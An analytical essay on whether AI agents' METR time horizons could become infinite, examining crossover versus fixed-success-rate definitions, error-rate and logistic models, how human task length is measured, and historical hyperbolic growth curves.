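In the comments under the AI Futures Project's post, a reader with a background in physics argued that an AI could be superhuman with a finite horizon. The reader estimated that a software engineer does about ten years of uninterrupted work in a career, so an AI that completes ten-year tasks 80% of the time could do anything one engineer could. The reader thought even a one-month horizon might be enough for a superhuman coder, and that horizons would then keep growing exponentially through 100 and 1,000 years.

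Under METR's definition, this objection succeeds. The horizon can stay finite when AIs become better than people, so superhuman AI gives no reason to expect it to reach infinity. Under the crossover definition, an AI with a ten-year horizon is still worse than people at much longer tasks, so it doesn't yet beat them at every length. But a company that wants to replace its coding staff may not care about those tasks. The forecast has to predict when an AI can do the company's work, and that could happen while the horizon is still finite under either definition.

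The same reader called an infinite horizon incoherent because even a godlike AI is a finite system. The reader gave the example of moving n one-kilogram blocks by one meter, for which an infinite horizon would require infinite energy. titotal similarly objected that an infinite horizon, taken literally, would mean a task that a person could complete only with infinite time, and that people could accomplish a lot in an absurdly long but finite time.

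However, an infinite crossover horizon means that the AI is at least as good a choice as the person for tasks of every finite length, so it doesn't require an infinite task. The AI and the person both need more energy to move more blocks, and both can accomplish more with more years. The objection is much stronger against a horizon defined by a fixed success rate, because an AI with an infinite 80% horizon would have to succeed 80% of the time at tasks of any length, regardless of how well people could do them.

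*AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* describes one way this argument could fail. Some tasks take a long time because they are hard, and others because they have many steps, such as adding many levels to a video game. A skilled enough AI can do the hard ones. But if every step carries some chance of an error that the AI can't recover from, its success rate falls toward zero as the number of steps grows, so its horizon at any fixed success rate stays finite. The crossover horizon can still be infinite, because people make errors too, and an AI that makes fewer per step stays ahead of them however many steps there are.

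The two definitions can give very different horizons, as chess shows. The physicist suggested measuring the difficulty of chess puzzles by how long they take a grandmaster. Chess engines are superhuman, but they don't solve infinitely long puzzles, and their ratings are finite and still rising. Yet almost anyone who needs a position analyzed is better off asking an engine than a grandmaster, no matter how long the grandmaster would take. The engines' crossover horizon is therefore effectively infinite, and they reached it through steady improvement. So chess is a good counterexample to the claim that superhuman AIs have infinite fixed-rate horizons, but it supports the claim about crossover horizons.

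The reader also doubted that performance is linear in time. AI success tends to rise with the logarithm of computing time and then level off, and METR's AIs worked within fixed computing budgets. Performance also has no natural unit, so anyone can choose a scale that makes the human line straight. Changing the scale doesn't move the crossing, since equal performances stay equal, but a scale that straightens the human line won't usually straighten the AI line.

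If the AI's performance does level off, whether its horizon can become infinite depends on whether human performance levels off too. Suppose a person gains 10 points an hour without limit and an AI tops out at 1,000 points. The person catches up within 100 hours. If each year's AI tops out twice as high as the last, the horizon can double every year forever without becoming infinite. But the physicist thought that any finite mind has an upper limit, even Einstein with a hundred years to work. If people have such a limit, an AI with a higher limit that stays ahead until they reach theirs is never overtaken. The physicist's claim therefore makes an infinite crossover horizon easier to reach.

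### From an eventual blow-up to a bend today

Even if the horizon must become infinite one day, the next doubling need not be faster than the last. Suppose a 12-hour horizon doubles every 100 days for 20 doublings, and each doubling after that takes half as long as the one before, so 50 days, then 25 days and so on. The horizon becomes infinite on day 2,100, but its growth is exactly exponential for the first 2,000 days, until it reaches about 6,000 working years. For any horizon shorter than that, an exponential forecast would give the right date, while a forecast that assumes doublings speed up from now on would give the wrong one.

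On AXRP, Lifland said it would be strange for AIs to go suddenly from failing most long tasks to succeeding at tasks of every length. He expected success curves to flatten along the way, although he thought this might not be happening yet. His argument is a good reason to expect some kind of transition, but it doesn't establish when the transition starts. A commenter on the crossing-point analysis expected exponential growth until the last few doublings. The AI Futures Project once had a setting for exponential growth that becomes superexponential after a certain point, but the project member who replied to Hilton called this fairly ad hoc and thought they might remove it.

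Kokotajlo accepts that the horizon might jump. In the footnote to the AI Futures Project's post, he argues that nobody knows when the jump would come, so the probability that it has already happened should still rise fairly smoothly over time. For example, if there is a 10% chance of a jump each year, the chance that it has happened is 10% after one year, 27% after three and 52% after seven.

This is a good reason to include early dates in a forecast, but it doesn't justify a smooth superexponential curve. If the horizon has a 10% chance of jumping to infinity each year, the median forecast follows the exponential for six years and is infinite by the seventh. A jump also comes without warning, whereas on a smooth curve the doubling times shorten beforehand. Kokotajlo says that, in theory, growth should speed up a year or two before horizons shoot to infinity, and he thinks it plausible but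 unlikely that the faster growth since 2024 is that speedup. Progress on other benchmarks sped up too, including ones that nobody expects to be superexponential. AI companies also began scaling up reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) around then, and he doubts they can keep doing so at the same pace.

The choice of curve has a large effect on the forecasts. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* reports that switching the AI Futures Model from its default superexponential to an exponential moves its forecast for superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. With Kokotajlo's settings, the same switch delays the forecast for the automated coder by five years, to 2034. Also using the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent models brings the exponential forecast to 2030, only a year later than his superexponential forecast.

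Kokotajlo isn't sure, though, that the other settings should stay the same. He thinks a forecaster who insists on an exponential needs a different definition of a horizon, because an exponential crossover horizon would never lead to an AI that beats people on tasks of every length. The horizon an automated coder needs would then change too, and he doesn't know whether a month at 80% reliability would be enough or whether the horizon would have to be 100 years.

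## Checking what an infinite horizon requires of success rates

Under METR's definition, an agent has an infinite 50% horizon if its success rate never falls below 50%, however long the task. Each task still has a finite length, but the agent must succeed at least half the time even on tasks that would take a person a year, a century or a million years. Whether that is possible depends on how the risk of failure builds up over a long task.

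### A constant error rate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple model. An agent runs the same risk of a fatal error, one it never recovers from, in every minute of a task. The minutes are human working time, as in METR's horizons. If λ is the error rate, the chance of getting through a task of length t is:

p = e^(−λt)

Setting p to 50% and solving for t gives a 50% horizon of ln 2/λ, or 0.693/λ. The 80% horizon is ln(1/0.8)/λ, or 0.223/λ. The 80% horizon is always 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it. Radioactive atoms decay by the same formula, which is why Ord calls the 50% horizon a half-life. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

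In this model, a 12-hour horizon means one fatal error per 17 hours of work on average, and each doubling of the horizon halves the error rate. An agent with an 80% horizon of ten working years would still make one fatal error in about 45 working years on average. The horizon at any reliability level becomes infinite only when the error rate reaches exactly zero, so the 50%, 80% and 99% horizons would all become infinite on the same day.

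Ord found that this formula fitted METR's early data about as well as the logistic curve did, with one parameter instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 0.25 times its 50% horizon, reasonably close to the predicted 0.32 given the noise. The formula fits Claude Opus 4.6 less well. A 12-hour half-life implies an 80% horizon of almost four hours, but METR's estimate is 71 minutes. The same half-life implies success rates of 94% on one-hour tasks and 18% on 30-hour tasks, where METR's curve gives 82% and 37%. Opus 4.6 fails more short tasks than a constant error rate predicts, and its success rate then falls more slowly as tasks get longer.

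People also do better on long tasks than the model predicts. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. Under the model, that would imply a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but Ord read their actual rate from the chart as above 20%. He suggested that people may be better at repairing earlier mistakes, but noted that the chart pools people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

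### How success could level off

If an agent's error rate changes during a task, its success rate is e^(−R), where R is the error rate added up over the whole task. The 50% horizon is infinite if R never exceeds 0.693, no matter how long the task is, and the 80% horizon is infinite if R never exceeds 0.223.

A falling error rate isn't enough to meet this condition. The three agents in the table all start with 0.1 fatal errors per hour, and t is the number of hours into the task.

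| Error rate per hour | 95% horizon | 80% horizon | 50% horizon | Success on extremely long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 throughout | 31 minutes | 2.2 hours | 6.9 hours | approaches 0% |
| 0.1/(1 + t) | 40 minutes | 8.3 hours | 1,023 hours | approaches 0% |
| 0.1/(1 + t)² | 63 minutes | infinite | infinite | levels off at 90% |

With an error rate of 0.1/(1 + t), the total risk is 0.1 · ln(1 + t), which grows very slowly but without limit. If the error rate is 0.1/(1 + t)² instead, the total risk is 0.1 · t/(1 + t), which never reaches 0.1, so success levels off at e^(−0.1), or about 90%. The schedules of doubling times differ in the same way, since 100/n adds up to infinity and 100/n² doesn't.

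So an agent can make fatal errors and still have an infinite horizon, provided it becomes reliable fast enough as the work goes on. It might do this by testing each part before building on it, or by learning the project well enough to catch its own mistakes. But the requirement is severe, since by hour 999 the agent in the last row makes fatal errors at a rate of one per ten million hours.

There is some evidence that error rates fall during a task, though not this fast. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant error rate after seeing METR's data refitted with a Weibull curve. This curve sets the total risk up to time t to (t/s)^k, where s is a time scale. The error rate is constant if k is 1 and falls during the task if k is below 1. Every AI had a k below 1, with most near 0.6, and people had a k of about 0.37. However,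 (t/s)^k grows without limit for any k above zero, so both the AIs and the people have finite horizons on this curve.

The error rates may not be falling at all. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern, a possibility Ord raised in a 2025 footnote. Suppose an agent makes 0.5 fatal errors per hour on half of all tasks and 0.01 on the other half. The average rate starts at 0.26. After ten hours, almost every attempt still going is on an easy task, so the average has dropped to 0.014, even though the rate on each task hasn't changed. Zhao proves that error rates that stay constant within each task and vary only between tasks could produce any of METR's logistic curves with a slope β of 1 or less.

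A mixture of tasks can also make success level off without error correction. In Zhao's model, if the agent has no risk of failure on some tasks, its success rate falls toward their share of all tasks instead of toward zero. If they make up 60% of tasks at every length, the 50% horizon is infinite and the 80% horizon is finite. The agent would fail almost all of the other 40% once they were long enough, so an infinite 50% horizon doesn't imply a 50% chance of success on any particular long task. But the share of tasks without risk would have to stay at 60% as tasks got longer, and METR's data provides no evidence that it would.

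Zhao used repeated attempts to separate the two explanations. If an agent's error rate is constant during a task, the chance that two one-hour attempts both succeed should equal the chance that one attempt at a two-hour task does. If the error rate falls during a task, the second hour of the long attempt is less likely to contain an error than the first hour of a new attempt, so the long attempt should succeed more often than both short ones do.

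Zhao found no clear case of success leveling off in METR's data. For the five most capable AIs in the original suite, two attempts at a task both succeeded about as often as one attempt at a task only 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, which suggests that error rates rise during a task. The result is less consistent in Time Horizon 1.1. When Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people, it was no longer statistically clear for any of the ten most capable AIs. The method also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task continued for another hour. Difficulty may instead grow faster than human time, which would produce the same pattern. So there is little evidence that today's agents correct errors well enough for their success to level off.

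### A logistic curve with a falling slope

METR's logistic formula takes a simpler form when written in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − β · ln t

If t is in hours, a is the log-odds of success on a one-hour task. β is the slope, as before. The 50% horizon is e^(a/β), because log-odds are zero at 50%. For another reliability level with log-odds L, the horizon is e^((a − L)/β), where L is 1.39 at 80% and 2.20 at 90%.

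Suppose a stays at 2, which means 88% success on one-hour tasks, and the slope falls toward zero.

| Slope β | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 90% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 hours | 1.8 hours | 49 minutes |
| 0.5 | 55 hours | 3.4 hours | 40 minutes |
| 0.25 | 1.5 working years | 12 hours | 27 minutes |
| 0.1 | 243,000 working years | 463 hours | 8 minutes |
| 0 | infinite | infinite | zero |

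At a slope of zero, the agent succeeds 88% of the time at every task length. This is above 50% and 80%, so the 50% and 80% horizons are infinite. The agent doesn't reach 90% at any length, so the 90% horizon is zero. The agent hasn't improved on one-hour tasks, and it has become worse on anything shorter.

That last feature comes from the logistic formula, which can level off above 0% only by being flat everywhere. A real agent could succeed on almost all short tasks while its success rate leveled off at 88% on long ones, as in the last row of the error-rate table. Its 90% horizon would then be finite but above zero. The formula can't describe such an agent exactly, because any slope above zero makes success fall toward 0% as tasks get longer. METR's method will therefore give a finite horizon even for an agent whose success rate has leveled off.

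The 50% horizon can also become infinite while the slope stays the same, if a grows without limit. Success at every task length then approaches 100%, and reaches it when the horizon becomes infinite. With β fixed at 0.6, an agent with a 50% horizon of 1,000 working years would fail about 1 in 800 tasks that take 30 hours and 1 in 6,000 that take one hour. Because AIs occasionally fail even trivial tasks, METR tried a version of its curve that caps success at 99.5% by multiplying every predicted rate by 0.995. With that cap, the 50%, 80% and 99% horizons can all become infinite, but the 99.9% horizon is always zero.

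A blow-up date has to be given for a particular reliability level. Imagine that an agent's success rate on very long tasks levels off at 40% this year, and that this level rises by ten percentage points a year. Its 50% horizon becomes infinite after one year, its 80% horizon after four and its 90% horizon after five. Someone who needs 99% reliability has to wait almost six years, about five years after the headline 50% horizon becomes infinite.

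The AI 2027 forecast extrapolated the 80% horizon, so its blow-up in January 2029 means 80% success on tasks of every length. Many other forecasts use METR's 50% horizon. A forecaster who applies the same first doubling time and shrink factor to both horizons gets the same blow-up date, because the date doesn't depend on the starting horizon. The ratio between the two horizons then stays constant, and so does the slope if the success curve is logistic. The forecaster has therefore assumed, perhaps without noticing, that the agent reaches 100% success at every length. If success levels off at 70% instead, only the 50% horizon becomes infinite.

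### Whether success curves are flattening

Lifland predicted on AXRP that success curves will flatten before the horizon becomes infinite, which is a prediction about β. He expected some combination of better results on the longest tasks and a flatter slope, as agents improve at planning and correcting their errors.

The early data support his remark that this might not be happening yet. Kwa and colleagues measured doubling times of 204 days for the 80% horizon and 207 days for the 50% horizon, so the two were growing together and the slope was roughly stable. The gap between them later widened. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *metr time horizons now 10x year* said the two horizons no longer grew together and called this a "big trend break". But another, under the post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, saw no steady change in the ratio between them from one AI to the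 next.

Zhao fitted a separate slope to each AI on Time Horizon 1.1. The table lists the ten most capable in order of horizon. The horizons differ a little from METR's because Zhao processed the data differently.

| AI | 50% horizon | Slope β | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.7 hours | 0.87 | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.7 hours | 0.95 | 23% |
| o3 | 3.1 hours | 0.90 | 22% |
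| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.6 hours | 1.01 | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 hours | 0.79 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 0.80 | 18% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 5.6 hours | 0.87 | 20% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 7.8 hours | 0.69 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.1 hours | 0.61 | 10% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.2 hours | 0.67 | 13% |

The three AIs with the longest horizons also have the lowest slopes, which looks like the flattening Lifland predicted. But Zhao gives no confidence intervals for the slopes, and there are several reasons to doubt that the flattening is real.

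A low slope can itself produce a long horizon. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizons without its failures on tasks under 15 minutes, the curve became steeper and the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. Those two horizons imply a slope of 0.9 to 1, instead of 0.6. Other AIs' slopes would probably rise too if METR treated their easy failures the same way, so Opus 4.6's slope might still be lower than theirs. But Lifland's prediction is about agents getting better at long tasks, and much of Opus 4.6's low slope comes from failures on short ones.

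Errors in the human times also flatten the curve. When METR tried to correct for them, its estimates for Opus 4.6 became 7 hours 38 minutes at 50% and 76 minutes at 80%, which imply a slope of about 0.77. METR considers this correction very uncertain. Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure contained a mistake that made every curve slightly too shallow, so slopes calculated from older figures aren't comparable with those calculated from newer figures.

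Uneven task difficulty has a similar effect. If some two-hour tasks are much harder for an AI than others, its average success rate falls more gradually with length than its success rate on any one kind of task. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, modeling this variation changed the 80% horizons by about a factor of ten (Moss, 2026). A suite with more varied long tasks could therefore produce flatter success curves without any change in the agents.

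Ord reports separate fits that show no flattening. The Weibull k, which plays a similar role to the slope, changed little as AIs improved over the years. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a lower k, closer to that of humans, because its 50% horizon was excellent but its 80% horizon was only average. He was puzzled to find that its k was similar to that of other AIs, and thought there might be too little data on any single AI to tell. These fits also predate Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, two of the three AIs with the lowest slopes in Zhao's table.

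Some of the best-performing fits can't detect flattening. METR predicted results on unseen groups of tasks most accurately when it gave all AIs the same slope. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this on 11 of 12 accuracy measures, then used a shared slope in their baseline and in both of their new statistical models. Logistic curves with a shared slope make every AI's 80% horizon the same fraction of its 50% horizon, even if the true fractions differ. With the shared slope, METR's 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 is a little over 8 hours.

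The accuracy of the shared slope is still some evidence against large differences in slope between AIs. If the slopes varied a lot, separate slopes should have predicted better, unless the noise in estimating them outweighed the benefit. But METR's comparison covers all the AIs together, so it could miss a change that affects only the most recent few.

Opus 4.6's fitted success rate has already dropped to 37% at a task length of 30 hours, so METR's longest tasks can rule out an infinite 50% horizon for it more directly than these slopes can. They can't rule out an infinite horizon at a lower success rate. If Opus 4.6's success rate stopped falling at 37%, the model would already have an infinite 30% horizon, and METR's suite has no tasks long enough to show it.

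## Deciding whether human working time can measure a very long horizon

The longest tasks in METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite take a person about 30 hours. Forecasters use the same scale for horizons of ten years, or 125 years in Lifland's estimate for an automated coder, and a superexponential curve extends it to infinity. The AI Futures Project concedes that its case for an infinite horizon "depends on how you interpret horizon lengths". Interpreting them is difficult because nobody has ever put 100 years of work into a task.

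### What a 100-year task could mean

Someone who says that a task takes a human 100 years might mean that one person would need that long, if a career could last that long. They might also mean that a team's hours add up to 100 years, or that the project takes 100 years from start to finish.

Suppose 50 engineers take four calendar years to build an operating system, for a total of 200 working years. A lone engineer with an unlimited career could skip the meetings and handovers, but would have to learn every specialty on the team. If coordination takes up 40% of the team's hours and the extra learning takes 30 years, the lone engineer needs 150 years.

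The table shows when a forecast would reach each horizon length, starting from AI 2027's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months.

| Reading | Length of the task | Months, constant doubling time | Months, each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 4 working years | 67 | 36 |
| One person, unlimited career | 150 working years | 91 | 40 |
| Team's summed hours | 200 working years | 93 | 40 |

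Switching from calendar time to summed hours delays the forecast date by 25 months if the doubling time is constant, but by only four months if each doubling is shorter than the last. A forecaster who uses the superexponential curve may therefore never notice that the choice between the two measures was unsettled.

Calendar time and summed hours also depend on staffing. If the company had used 100 engineers and finished in three years, the same operating system would be a three-year task by calendar time and a 300-year task by summed hours. The time a lone engineer would need doesn't depend on staffing. It is also closest to what METR measures, since METR's testers work alone and METR (2026), in a January note on the limits of its method, describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labor an AI can replace. But nobody can observe it, so someone has to make up the numbers, as with the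 40% and the 30 years above, and decide whether the engineer can use tools that other people invent in the meantime.

What a horizon implies depends on whether task length means one person's working time or the summed hours of everyone who worked on the task. A reader of the AI Futures Project's post used the first meaning, arguing that an AI with 80% reliability on 200-year tasks would be superhuman because no human can do something that takes 200 years. The same AI would only have matched a mid-sized software team if lengths are summed hours, since the 50 engineers did 200 years of work in four.

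METR's tasks are also self-contained, whereas most tasks that take people months require collaboration. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole project unaided. METR says there is no right answer about which it means, because none of its tasks involves back-and-forth with a person.

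Long projects also tend to mix different kinds of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. At that ratio, an AI with a 100-year horizon for software would have a horizon of one to two and a half years for work that depends on reading a screen. Building an operating system involves both kinds of work. Even within software, Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising steadily with the logarithm of human time beyond 30 hours. It might level off or rise much faster.

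### Counting only the people who succeed

METR typically has about four people attempt each task but uses only the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks, it had to use an expert's figure instead.

Filan's task, which only one person in 10,000 can do, therefore counts as a one-hour task. But an employer who had to find that person by giving the task to one candidate after another would pay for about 10,000 hours of work on average, or five working years.

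Lifland agreed on AXRP that this is unintuitive, but said that in practice only a few of METR's testers had failed. Failures were more common than he suggested. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that people succeeded in 61% of their attempts at HCAST, the collection that supplies most of METR's tasks. Only 110 of the 189 HCAST tasks had at least one success.

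METR leaves out failed attempts because testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. It could instead treat a failed attempt of eight hours as evidence that the task takes more than eight hours. Suppose two people finish a task in four hours each and two others give up after eight hours each. METR would record four hours. But if everyone has the same chance of finishing in each hour, two successes in 24 hours of work means one success per 12 hours on average. Half of all people would then need more than 8.3 hours, which is over twice METR's figure.

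METR accepts that counting failures this way would increase its estimates of task length. The increase would probably be largest for long tasks, where people fail most often. Horizons would then grow faster than METR's chart shows. If the correction rose steeply enough with task length, it could bend a straight trend upward, so the method of timing people can affect whether growth looks superexponential.

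Lifland prefers a definition that doesn't depend on who succeeds. He would pick a typical practitioner or a selected expert, assume they always finish eventually, and measure how long they take. The length of Filan's task would then be the time a typical practitioner needs to learn what the one successful person knows, which could be years.

There is some support for the assumption that people would always finish a task given enough time. The AI Futures Project notes that people in METR's study could usually do better on a hard task by spending more time on it. But that is much weaker than always finishing, and nobody could wait long enough to check. The definition also leaves open whether to measure the time of a typical person or an expert, which is a large difference.

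The choice of people and how they are motivated can greatly change the measured horizon. In the AI 2027 forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic gave two central estimates of the horizon a superhuman coder needs: ten years for longer versions of METR's tasks, using METR's way of timing people, and six months for real work timed on the best humans with strong incentives. The same AI can therefore be described as having a ten-year or a six-month horizon, though part of this twentyfold gap comes from the difference between real work and METR's tasks rather than the choice of people.

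### Why the AI needs a budget

If a person with unlimited time could try every possible strategy, as Lifland assumes, an AI with unlimited computing could do the same.

Suppose a task takes a person 1,000 hours and costs $100,000 at $100 an hour. An AI has a 0.1% chance of completing it on each attempt, each attempt costs $500, and a test shows whether the result works. With a budget of $5 million, the AI gets 10,000 attempts and almost certainly succeeds. With $100,000, the same amount the person's work costs, it gets 200 attempts and has an 18% chance of success. The task is therefore within the AI's 80% horizon on the larger budget but well beyond it on the smaller one.

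An AI that can retry without limit and recognize a correct answer needs only some chance of success at every task length to have an infinite horizon. That would make the horizon useless as a measure of ability.

On AXRP, Lifland said that METR has no specific rule for how much an AI may spend. In his own models, an AI's success counts only if the AI is at least as efficient as a human. In the AI 2027 forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic defined this as finishing at least as quickly and cheaply as a person. They thought this requirement wouldn't change METR's existing results, because METR had spent less on the AIs than people would have cost. They estimated that the AIs were about 30 times cheaper on the median task, perhaps five to ten times cheaper on average, and roughly five times faster.

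The rule ties the horizon to wages and computing prices. If attempts become eight times cheaper, the AI in the example gets 1,600 of them for $100,000, and its chance of success rises to 80%. Its horizon now includes the task, even though the AI is no more likely to succeed on any single attempt. A forecaster who adopts the rule should therefore expect cheaper computing alone to produce some horizon growth.

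The rule also does not exclude search when search is cheap. A person trying every ten-letter password by hand, one per second, would need almost 20 million working years. A computer trying a billion per second needs 39 hours and costs far less. If the task's length is the time a person needs by hand, this simple program has completed a 20-million-year task within budget. But a person with a computer would write the same program, so the task is short if the person is allowed to use one. The length of a very long task can therefore depend more on the tools people have than on how hard the task is to plan and carry out.

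### Tasks made long by repetition

The physicist's objection to an infinite horizon is that moving ever more blocks would take infinite energy. This objection relies on a task that is long because it repeats the same step. If each block takes a minute, moving a million blocks would take one person 8.3 working years, or 1,000 people about two working days.

METR doesn't count bulk work as a long task, so this would be a one-minute task done a million times. Adding blocks never makes the task longer, so the question of infinite energy doesn't arise.

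If repetition does count as length, an infinite horizon is very easy to achieve. Setting aside breakdowns, a forklift that moves one block faster and more cheaply than a person can do the same for a trillion blocks. It meets Lifland's efficiency requirement at every length, so it has an infinite horizon for moving blocks even though it can't plan anything. An infinite horizon on tasks like these therefore isn't evidence that an AI could run a long project.

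Building an operating system is different because its parts depend on each other. The way programs share memory constrains almost everything the team builds later, and a poor choice may not cause trouble for years. An AI that can write each part separately may still fail to build a working system. METR's rule accounts for this kind of difficulty by excluding repetition, but it gives no way to measure projects that divide only partly into independent pieces, as most large ones do.

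Another reader of the AI Futures Project's post suggested that an AI might divide a project itself by building software that splits the work into parts, tests each one and saves progress along the way. Building that software might require a much shorter horizon than completing the project directly, so METR's measurements could understate what the AI can do. The reader acknowledged that designing the split might then be the hard part. One of the forecasters replied that the concern was valid and could justify slightly lowering the horizon an automated coder needs. However, METR had since tried running AIs with other supporting software and become somewhat more confident that it was measuring their full ability.

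Lifland and Jurkovic also considered more than working time in a second forecasting method. They first estimated how long it would take before AIs could do one-month tasks with clear instructions and tests, then added time for difficulties that can differ between projects that take a person equally long. Lifland's median estimates were three months of progress for handling large codebases, six for working without supplied tests and 1.4 for managing several interacting projects.

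### Counting the share of work within reach

A forecaster can avoid many of these problems by estimating what share of people's actual work an AI can do. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) forecasts such a share directly, using eight parameters to the AI Futures Model's 33. Tadepalli, who studies whether AI could speed up its own development, calculates the share from the horizon.

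The method sorts tasks by how long they take people and assumes that an AI can do every task up to its horizon h and none beyond it. The share left over is then the fraction of all working hours in tasks longer than h. Tadepalli assumes that above some length h₀ this share follows a power law:

share left over = c · (h/h₀)^(−k)

Here c is the share in tasks longer than h₀, and the index k sets how quickly the remaining share falls as the horizon grows. With h₀ at four hours, Tadepalli estimates k at 1.31. Each doubling of the horizon then cuts the remaining share by about 60%, because 2^(−1.31) is about 0.40.

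The index of 1.31 describes hours of work, not numbers of tasks. In a set of 100 one-hour tasks and one 100-hour task, the long task is 1% of the tasks but half of the work. A fit that counts every task equally gives an index of 1.74.

The table shows how much of the work in tasks longer than four hours is left as the horizon grows, for Tadepalli's central value and both ends of the range.

| Horizon | Doublings from 4 hours | Left over, k = 0.52 | Left over, k = 1.31 | Left over, k = 1.87 |
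|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 1 | 70% | 40% | 27% |
| 16 hours | 2 | 49% | 16% | 7.5% |
| 128 hours | 5 | 16% | 1.1% | 0.15% |
| 4,096 hours (about 2 working years) | 10 | 2.7% | 0.011% | 0.0002% |

On this scale, an infinite horizon means only that the share of work within reach is 100%. The final approach to infinity adds very little to that share. AI 2027's curve takes eight months to go from ten working years to infinity, and those months cover 0.0014% of the work in tasks longer than four hours if k is 1.31, or 1.2% if k is 0.52.

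But the tail is a guess, because Tadepalli fitted it to 15 tasks, none of which took people longer than 18.5 hours. The low end of the range comes from starting the same fit at one hour. The high end comes from a study of open-source developers, whom METR had asked to contribute jobs of at most two hours. In METR's suite, tasks longer than four hours make up 74% of the hours and tasks longer than eight hours make up 37%, so doubling the length from four to eight hours removed half of the remainder rather than 60%.

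The two indices are also inconsistent with each other. In a power law, if the number of tasks longer than T falls as T^(−a), the total hours in those tasks fall as T^(−(a−1)), because their average length grows in proportion to T. The index for hours should therefore be exactly 1 lower than the index for tasks, but Tadepalli's estimates differ by only 0.43.

The missing longer tasks could explain this. If the sample is cut off at 18.5 hours, both estimates are consistent with an index for hours close to zero. There would then be about as much work in tasks of 8 to 16 hours as in tasks of 4 to 8 hours, and the share left over would depend almost entirely on how long the longest tasks are. Fifteen tasks are too few to establish that the index is close to zero, but they are also too few to justify much confidence in the 60%.

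A power law also has no longest task, so the share within reach never gets to 100% at any finite horizon. Real work may well have a longest task. In GDPval, a collection of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, the longest takes 605 hours. That is less than six doublings from a 12-hour horizon, and steady exponential growth would reach it. So an AI need not have an infinite horizon to do 100% of the work people do.

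The assumption that an AI succeeds at every task up to its horizon and none beyond it is also very rough. Claude Opus 4.6 fails almost a fifth of one-hour tasks despite its 12-hour horizon, and success may level off on long tasks. The tasks also aren't a sample of real research work. METR rates them on 16 kinds of messiness, and on average a task has 3.2 of them.

The share also doesn't measure how well an AI does the work. If an AI beats the best researchers at choosing research directions, Tadepalli counts it as more efficient at that task, but the share within reach stays the same. An AI can reach 100% on this scale just by being able to do whatever people do, whereas the argument for an infinite horizon starts from an AI that beats people at tasks of every length.

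## Choosing where to stop using the curve

A forecaster can use a curve that reaches infinity without believing that part of it, by deciding in advance where to stop using the curve. Other growth models also reach infinity at a finite date, and the date predicted by one of the oldest has just passed.

### A date for infinite population

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola to about two thousand years of world population. Their curve made population inversely proportional to the time left before Friday, 13 November 2026, when it would become infinite. A month before that date, *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao et al., 2026) noted that the population was still finite. The date has now passed, and the world population is a little over 8 billion.

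*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) estimates that population growth departed from the hyperbolic curve in 1970, almost 57 years before the curve reaches infinity. Each doubling on a hyperbola takes half as long as the one before. The fitted population had doubled about five times between the year 1 and 1970, and its next doubling would have taken 28 years, but the actual population took about 45 years to double.

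The table scales the curve to 3 billion people in 1960 and compares its dates with the real ones.

| World population | Year on the curve | Actual year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 1976 | 1974 |
| 6 billion | 1993 | 1999 |
| 8 billion | 2001 | 2022 |
| 10 billion | 2006 | not yet |
| Infinite | 2026 | never |

Someone in 1960 could have used this curve to predict fairly well when the world would add its next few billion people. The error then grew quickly, from six years at six billion to 21 years at eight billion, because the curve kept getting steeper while real growth slowed.

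Kendiukhov defends models of this kind, including his own model of AI, although he accepts that nothing reaches infinity in practice. He argues that the infinity can stand for a change of regime, and that a model can describe growth accurately over a limited period even if it fails outside that period. Both points hold for the population curve, which worked for a while before the regime changed. But the change came 57 years before the date when the curve reached infinity, so that date was a poor guide to when the change would happen.

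### Software that improves itself

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden model what happens once AI does all of a company's AI research. Better AI does more research, which produces still better AI. They hold the company's computing power fixed, so all the progress comes from software.

They measure software, S, by the labor it supplies. S doubles when an improvement is worth as much as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same computers. Combining their equations gives:

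dS/dt = k · S^(1 + λα − β)

The left side is the speed at which software improves, and k is a constant. λ accounts for duplicated effort when many researchers work at once. α is the weight of research labor as opposed to computing for experiments, and β sets how quickly new improvements get harder to find.

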